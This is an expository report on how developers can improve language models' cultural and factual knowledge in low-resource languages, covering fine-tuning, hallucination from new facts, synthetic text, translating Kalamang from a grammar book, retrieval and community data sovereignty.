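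A model that can't answer a question fully can often give a partial answer instead of refusing. Asked about the towel, it could reply: "I don't know what people in Jugihati call it. A gamcha is a handwoven towel, and some are named after the place where they are made, but I can't tell whether this one is. The weavers would know." This gives the user something true and a way to find out the rest. The model should suggest a kind of person to ask, such as a weaver or an elder, and name a particular organisation only if it has good evidence that the organisation exists. Otherwise it might make one up.

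A model can also respond with a question about what the user already knows, or search before replying when it is uncertain. A curator and a weaver need different answers, and one question about why they are asking would often be enough to tell them apart.

Scoring can easily overlook partial answers. AbstentionBench counts them as abstentions, and a test that rewards only the exact name would give the reply about the towel no credit. Developers who want models to write such replies need tests that reward the true part and penalise anything invented. They should also report results by language, as Yao and colleagues recommend for the share of requests a system handles. An average over 51 languages would hide that gpt-6-luna handled 59% of requests in English and 27% in Javanese.

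## Adding text and looking things up

If a model answers "I don't know" when asked what people in Jugihati call their towel, the user still doesn't have the name. To supply it, a developer has to either train the model on more text that includes "Buti gamcha" or find a document that contains the name and add it to the prompt. Both methods require that somebody has written the name down.

### Further pretraining

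Further pretraining continues the first stage of training on new text. Krikri's developers collected about 57 billion tokens of Greek to train their model, the Greek version of Llama 3.1 8B described earlier. They mixed in 21 billion tokens of English so that the model would retain what it had already learned.

Few low-resource languages have close to this much text. The 5 megabytes of Wolof in MADLAD come to perhaps 2 million tokens, nearly 30,000 times less than Krikri's Greek training text. Training on the Wolof text many times can teach a model vocabulary and spelling, but not facts the text doesn't contain.

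More text in a language also improves a model's fluency faster than its cultural knowledge. Almost any page of Bengali helps a model write Bengali, but it can learn the name Buti gamcha only from pages that mention it. Models often fail on facts that have ten relevant documents in the training data, so adding one such page among millions would probably help little.

A small translation experiment shows both a gain and a loss from training on particular languages. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on sentences in four varieties of Romansh, a language of eastern Switzerland, and in seven other languages with very little text. They scored translations from 0 to 1 with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. With no help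 in the prompt, the model's score for translating Romansh into German rose from 0.22 to 0.46 after fine-tuning.

The researchers then asked for translations into Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin, which were not in the training set, and put dictionary entries and sample translations in the prompt. The original model averaged 0.17 and the fine-tuned one 0.04. The fine-tuned model had learned Romansh but had become much worse at using this material to translate into other languages. Fine-tuning on translated sentences differs from pretraining on ordinary text, so pretraining may cause a loss of a different size. Still, a team that adapts a model to one language should test it on others and check whether it makes more things up, as some of the legal and biomedical models described earlier did.

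### Fine-tuning on cultural questions

Fine-tuning on questions and answers takes far less text, because developers can concentrate on facts that the model lacks. In *Culture Cartography*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025) built CultureExplorer, a tool for finding such facts. A language model proposes questions and answers on a topic such as gifts, and the tool highlights answers that the model rates as no more than 40% likely to be correct. Someone from the culture then corrects the answers, adds new ones or rewrites the question, and the model's next suggestions build on those changes. In one example, a Muslim annotator from Java changed a question about Christmas presents in Indonesia into one about Javanese gifts at Eid. The answers included the new banknotes that elders give to children in envelopes.

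Nineteen Indonesians and nine Nigerians produced 1,107 answers in this way. For comparison, annotators also wrote about 2,000 answers to fixed questions. DeepSeek R1, which could list up to 100 answers to each question, gave 82% to 85% of the CultureExplorer answers and 91% to 92% of the answers to the fixed questions. The answers it missed included *baseprah*, a communal meal in Borneo at which people of different social status eat together.

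Ziems and colleagues then trained two small models on each set and tested them on two existing benchmarks, BLEnD and CulturalBench. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning and further training on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model and training data | BLEnD, Nigeria | BLEnD, Indonesia | CulturalBench, Nigeria | CulturalBench, Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 56.0 | 66.5 | 50.0 | 46.2 |
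| Llama, fixed questions | 59.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 65.4 |
| Llama, CultureExplorer | 62.5 | 73.6 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2 7B, original | 64.9 | 79.8 | 68.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2, fixed questions | 63.6 | 77.4 | 68.2 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2, CultureExplorer | 65.5 | 78.7 | 72.7 | 73.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 19.2 percentage points is Llama's rise from 46.2% to 65.4% on CulturalBench for Indonesia. That test has 26 questions, so Llama went from 12 right answers to 17. The fixed questions produced exactly the same score. The paper's t-test finds the CultureExplorer gain statistically significant, but an exact test is safer with so few questions. Even if Llama gained five answers and lost none, the probability of so one-sided a result by chance is

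2 × (½)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 6%

which just misses the usual 5% threshold. The gains of about 7 points on BLEnD are much firmer, because it has more than 16,000 questions for each country. Qwen2 hardly changed on either benchmark.

The gains extend beyond the training questions, since other researchers wrote both benchmarks. But 1,107 answers can't contain the facts needed for roughly 35,000 BLEnD questions. Most of Llama's improvement must therefore have come from making better use of facts it had already learned, or from practice with this kind of question. That would also explain why Qwen2, which started with higher scores, gained so little. The experiment is thus better evidence that fine-tuning helps a model use what it has already learned than that it teaches the model missing facts. The benchmark scores also don't show whether Llama got worse at questions about Ghana or Malaysia, or became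 less likely to answer "I don't know".

Some cultural training deliberately discourages models from admitting what they don't know. *CulFiT* (2025), a method that trains models on machine-generated questions and critiques, gives an example about kin selection, the theory that animals help relatives because they share genes. Asked how kin selection affects altruism in France, the original Llama 3.1 replied that little research focused on France. The CulFiT version explained the general theory and scored 0.89, compared with 0.31 for the original. The paper calls it a "bad answer" to say that the effect in France is not well documented. But that statement may well be true, and the general theory would apply equally to Peru. Developers who train a model this way on thinly documented cultures could teach it to give generic answers when it should admit ignorance.

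### New facts and forgotten ones

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it worse at recalling old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a now-obsolete Google model. They asked it each quiz question many times, with different sample questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

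The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell along a nearly straight line:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *k* − 8.3 × *u*

Here *k* is the number of known examples the model has learned to answer, as a share of the whole training set, and *u* is the same for unknown examples. If half of the set is known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned them all. Since the model always answered, every loss of accuracy meant more false answers.

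In the most extreme case, the model knew none of the training facts beforehand. It still correctly answered 95.6% of test questions about the facts it had originally known best when training stopped early, but only 55.8% when training continued until it had memorised the whole training set.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training early or removing unknown facts from the training set. Both are sensible if the aim is to teach a model how to answer questions. Neither helps someone who wants the model to learn the name Buti gamcha, because stopping early ends training before the model has learned most of the new facts, and filtering the training set removes them.

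The effect also appears in newer models. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts outside the training set first rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. It stayed at about 96% when the training set contained only known facts. This study shares an author with the earlier one, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists work by other groups that found the same problem in long answers and in ordinary instruction data.

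Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of the damage. After one pass through the known facts, they saved a copy of the model. They then trained on all the facts while penalising the model for moving away from the saved copy's probabilities:

total penalty = penalty on the training answers + *λ* × difference from the saved copy

The constant *λ* sets how much the second term counts. With this method, called self-distillation, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes the simpler remedy of adding a small number of known facts late in training.

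Interference between similar things seems to cause the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues taught models facts about invented places, some with realistic names and some with random codes. After learning that "Bergadena" was in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the places had codes such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts.

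A cultural training set contains many similar items. Training a model on hundreds of new facts about Bengali textiles might make its answers about famous ones, such as Dhaka's muslin, less accurate. The model might also start to name Buti gamcha as the towel made in villages that make something else. These are guesses, but a developer can easily check them by asking the model about well-known textiles and neighbouring villages before and after training.

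### Text that machines write or translate

When a language has too little text, developers often have a language model write more or translate some from English. Translation adds Bengali text, but the facts and choice of subjects still come from English pages. A translated article on weddings may teach a model the Bengali words for bridesmaids and a white dress. If the corpus contains little else about weddings, the model could describe these customs instead of Bengali ones, even when someone asks in Bengali.

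Text that a model writes without looking anything up has the same gaps as the model. If its training data doesn't include a village's name for its towel, the model may invent one, such as "Jugihat Gamcha". A thousand synthetic pages could then repeat that name until it looks well documented, and the next model trained on them would learn it as fact.

Starting from real documents reduces this danger. Pham, Li and colleagues (2025) built CultureInstruct, a set of 430,000 training examples, by having a specialised model turn public web pages into questions and tasks. Fine-tuning on it improved scores on three types of cultural benchmark. The method can only draw on information that is already on the web.

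Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, combined three sources for 29 countries. They took names of dishes, clothes, festivals and so on from Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia, but it had the familiar gaps for many non-Western countries. They then had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest up to 300 more names for each country and topic. People from the country checked only the 30% of suggestions with the least search traffic, so the other 70% may contain undetected errors.

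The check was also lenient. Three people judged each item, and the researchers kept it if even one of them accepted it. This protects customs known only in one region, which most people in the country won't recognise. But if each judge mistakenly accepted 10% of invented items, the chance that at least one would accept a given invention is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

For nine of the countries, Stepanyan and colleagues also asked people about food, clothing and festivals. This added about 200 items per topic that the other two methods had missed. Asking people is slower and costs more, but it was the only one of the three methods that could collect knowledge from outside the web.

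Machine-written text can end up in training data through Wikipedia. In many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the largest collections of text, so developers rely on it heavily, including for translation software. People who don't speak the language can use that software to add articles, and later models learn from the mistakes in them. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the articles in the Greenlandic edition. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles there were uncorrected machine translations.

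A low-resource language may therefore have even less usable text than its file sizes suggest. Filtering software may not help, because it also needs good examples of the language. Before training on such a collection, a developer could pay a few fluent speakers to read 100 random pages, which would at least show whether 5% or half of the pages are bad.

### Learning Kalamang from one book

Kalamang is a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and practically no presence on the web. The linguist Eline Visser has published a grammar of it. In 2024, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues put material from this book into the prompts of language models and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The models' parameters stayed the same, so a model kept anything it learned about Kalamang only while the material was in its prompt.

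*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports the early chrF scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for translation into Kalamang. The best of the original models scored 45.8, and a human linguist who worked from the same materials scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the whole grammar book in its prompt, later scored 59.1. From these scores, it looked as though a model could read a grammar and apply its rules.

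Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) doubted this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, because a grammar book contains many translated sentences as well as explanations. They gave the sentences and the explanations separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model. The scores below use chrF++, a version that also takes word order into account, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

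| In the prompt | Length (tokens) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Example sentences with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all of the book's benefit came from its example sentences. This is convincing for translation into English, because plain sentences scored within 1.3 points of the whole book at less than a sixth of the length. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 7.8 points higher than plain sentences. The gap shrinks to 0.7 points only when the sentences come with glosses, in which a linguist gives the meaning of each part of each word. For example, the gloss for the Kalamang sentence meaning "The dog ate the fish" shows that *sor* means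 fish and that the ending *=at* marks it as the object.

The grammar may still have helped through the glosses, since a gloss is a compact grammatical analysis. But glosses also translate every word, so they may have helped mainly as a dictionary. A word list alone scored 29.1, more than the plain sentences. Either way, the long prose explanations added very little to the glossed examples.

A small, well-chosen set of sentences, about 800 tokens in all, scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, higher than the whole book. A conventional translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the book's sentences, came within 0.2 points of Gemini when it was given the book. For Nepali and Guarani, which have more text online, the book's translated sentences alone scored up to 4 points higher than the complete book.

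Shaw and colleagues ran a similar test with Kanuri, which has nearly 10 million speakers around Lake Chad but little digital text. They suspected that a grammar might be more useful for subjects that its examples don't cover, so half of their 2,000 test sentences were about health and humanitarian aid. The grammar helped, but translated sentences again helped most, according to both automatic scores and Kanuri speakers' judgements. The models were better at conveying the meaning than at producing natural Kanuri.

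Models can learn to use such material better. Šnajdr and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B by reinforcement learning. Every prompt included dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages, and the reward was the final translation's chrF score, which ranges from 0 to 1. On Kalamang and the four other languages outside the training set, the model's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.27, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.09. The researchers also trained and tested versions that each lacked one type of material. The score for English to Kalamang fell from 0.346 to 0.332 without the grammar passages, 0.273 without the example sentences and 0.263 without the dictionary.

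A score of 0.27 is still poor, but the approach could be used for many languages, because more than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar. For a team with money for fieldwork, these results favour recording and translating everyday sentences over describing more of the grammar, though linguists have other reasons to do the latter.

Translation would let Kalamang speakers use the information a model can provide in English. To describe how they conduct a funeral, the model would still need documents about the custom, unless one of the example sentences happens to mention it.

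### Searching before answering

Retrieval finds those documents when the user asks a question. A search program looks through a collection for passages that seem relevant and adds the best ones to the prompt. The developer can add one page about Buti gamcha today and the model can use it tomorrow, without the developer having to repeat the fact a thousand times or risk disturbing other facts. The user can also see where the answer came from.

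Rare names also cause trouble when searching for text. Older search methods match the words of the question. Newer ones, called dense retrieval, turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two on PopQA in *RPDR*. For questions about common names, the right answer appeared in the top ten passages 90% of the time with the best dense method and 54% with word matching. For rare names, word matching did better, at 63% compared with 55% for the best standard dense method. The networks that produce the numbers also learned from text, and they represent unfamiliar names badly.

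The same study raised the figure for rare names to 74.5% by training a dense method on questions about obscure things. The trained method still had trouble with unusually spelled names, and a system that chose between the two methods for each question did even better. A search tool for local customs should probably include word matching, along with alternative spellings and scripts.

Even with the right page in the prompt, a model may reason less well about unfamiliar things. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous subjects and replaced the people, places, numbers and dates with invented ones, keeping the logic the same. All nine models did worse on the altered versions when questions required reasoning and the answer depended on the replaced details. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. The models seldom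 gave the answer from the original passage, so they weren't just repeating what they remembered. A model given a page about an obscure village would presumably have some of the same difficulty, as well as the pull towards dominant accounts that Hasan and colleagues reported for English answers with Bengali passages.

In tests on cultural questions, search helps mainly with what people have already documented. Piyawat Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025), found that web search improved models' scores on multiple-choice questions about norms, objects and institutions. It also made stereotyped judgements more likely, and human evaluators saw no more familiarity with their cultures in the models' open-ended answers. This may be because the top search results about a people are often written for tourists or repeat clichés. A database that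 the researchers compiled themselves helped less, partly because it covered too little.

Ziems and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without search on the answers collected through CultureExplorer. On the Indonesian set, the model produced 66% of the answers without search and 62% with it, a difference that could be chance. On the Nigerian set, search lowered the figure from 70% to 55%. Ziems and colleagues call the data "Google-proof" and suggest that search makes the model focus on the best-known customs. The task may have exaggerated the harm, because it asked for up to 100 different examples, and a model that has just read a few pages may keep to what they mention. Also, one system's failure to find an answer through search doesn't prove that no page contains it.

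When no page about the subject exists, a search will still return something. A search for the village's towel might return an article about a more famous gamcha from Tangail, and a model that trusts its sources could then describe that gamcha as the village's and cite the article. Developers need to train models to check whether a passage is about the village in the question. If none is, someone will have to ask the weavers, but the model can at least report that it searched and found only pages about other places, which is more informative than "I don't know".

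### Knowledge that people keep to themselves

The weavers may be glad to tell a researcher what they call their towel, but other people have reasons not to want their knowledge in a model. Teachers in Hawai'i have thought about this more than most, because public schools there must teach Hawaiian culture, and 22 of those schools have programmes taught mainly in Hawaiian.

Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15 teachers at such schools and interviewed four for *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*. For stories and local knowledge, the teachers rely mostly on elders, other community members and a few archives that Hawaiians made and own. One teacher on Maui gets the stories of the school's town from his wife, who grew up there. Several teachers hesitated to use AI because they couldn't tell where its information came from. A librarian wanted to know what developers train it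 on and how they cite and protect that material. Another teacher found it worrying that a model usually answers even when its confidence is low.

Seven of them described the technology in positive terms and three in negative ones. Many hoped it would save time, since one set of lessons with Hawaiian content had taken about six weeks to prepare. They also wanted to know whose knowledge they were getting from it.

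For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 teachers on O'ahu to design tools for checking AI output. The teachers asked for a way to tell whether an answer reflected Western accounts or Native Hawaiian experience, and for a genealogy of its sources, because tracing where knowledge comes from is central to Hawaiian practice. A link to a web page would only partly meet this request, but a model that answers from its parameters usually can't meet it at all, which is a reason to prefer retrieval to further training.

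Advocates of data sovereignty hold that a community should own the data about it and decide how others use them. Zhao and colleagues explain that these advocates fear a new form of colonialism, in which companies digitise a people's stories, train products on them and give nothing back. On this view, adding a community's texts to the corpus without its permission is wrong even if the model's answers improve.

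Supporters of open language data worry more about people whom AI serves badly now. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* is a 2026 joint commitment by funders, charities, researchers and companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. They aim to help an estimated 3.4 billion people use AI in their own language and voice within five years. They plan a shared, openly licensed collection of language data that any developer can use. This would particularly help small local companies, which can't afford to collect their own recordings or negotiate with dozens of archives.

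The commitment also includes a promise to protect consent and data sovereignty, but these can conflict with open licences. An open licence typically lets anyone reuse the material permanently, so a community that changes its mind can't withdraw it, and removing a story from a trained model is even harder. The commitment refers to opening "non-proprietary" data, which may let a community keep some of its material closed, but it doesn't specify who would decide.

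Individual consent doesn't settle that either. The annotators in the CultureExplorer study agreed to take part, earned $20 an hour and could stop whenever they liked. They described their own customs, mostly harmless ones such as gifts and meals. But if an annotator had written about a ceremony that their group's elders restrict, that annotator's consent wouldn't have covered the rest of the group.

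It seems reasonable to release some material openly and restrict access to the rest. Dictionaries, everyday sentences and medical terms are very useful and seldom reveal anything private, so they could be published under an open licence if the speakers agree. Stories that belong to a family or a place could stay in an archive run by the community, and a model could search it on agreed terms. The community could name the storyteller, limit who sees each story and withdraw a story later. The archive's contract would have to forbid the AI company from saving the passages for training, because otherwise the archive would become another source of training text.

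Details of restricted ceremonies belong in neither the training data nor the sources a model looks up. A model can still respond well if it has only a public statement of what the community keeps private. It can then answer, "This community doesn't share the details of that ceremony with outsiders, so I can't describe it." Without such a statement, it may invent a rite, and the people concerned may be unable to correct it without revealing the real one.
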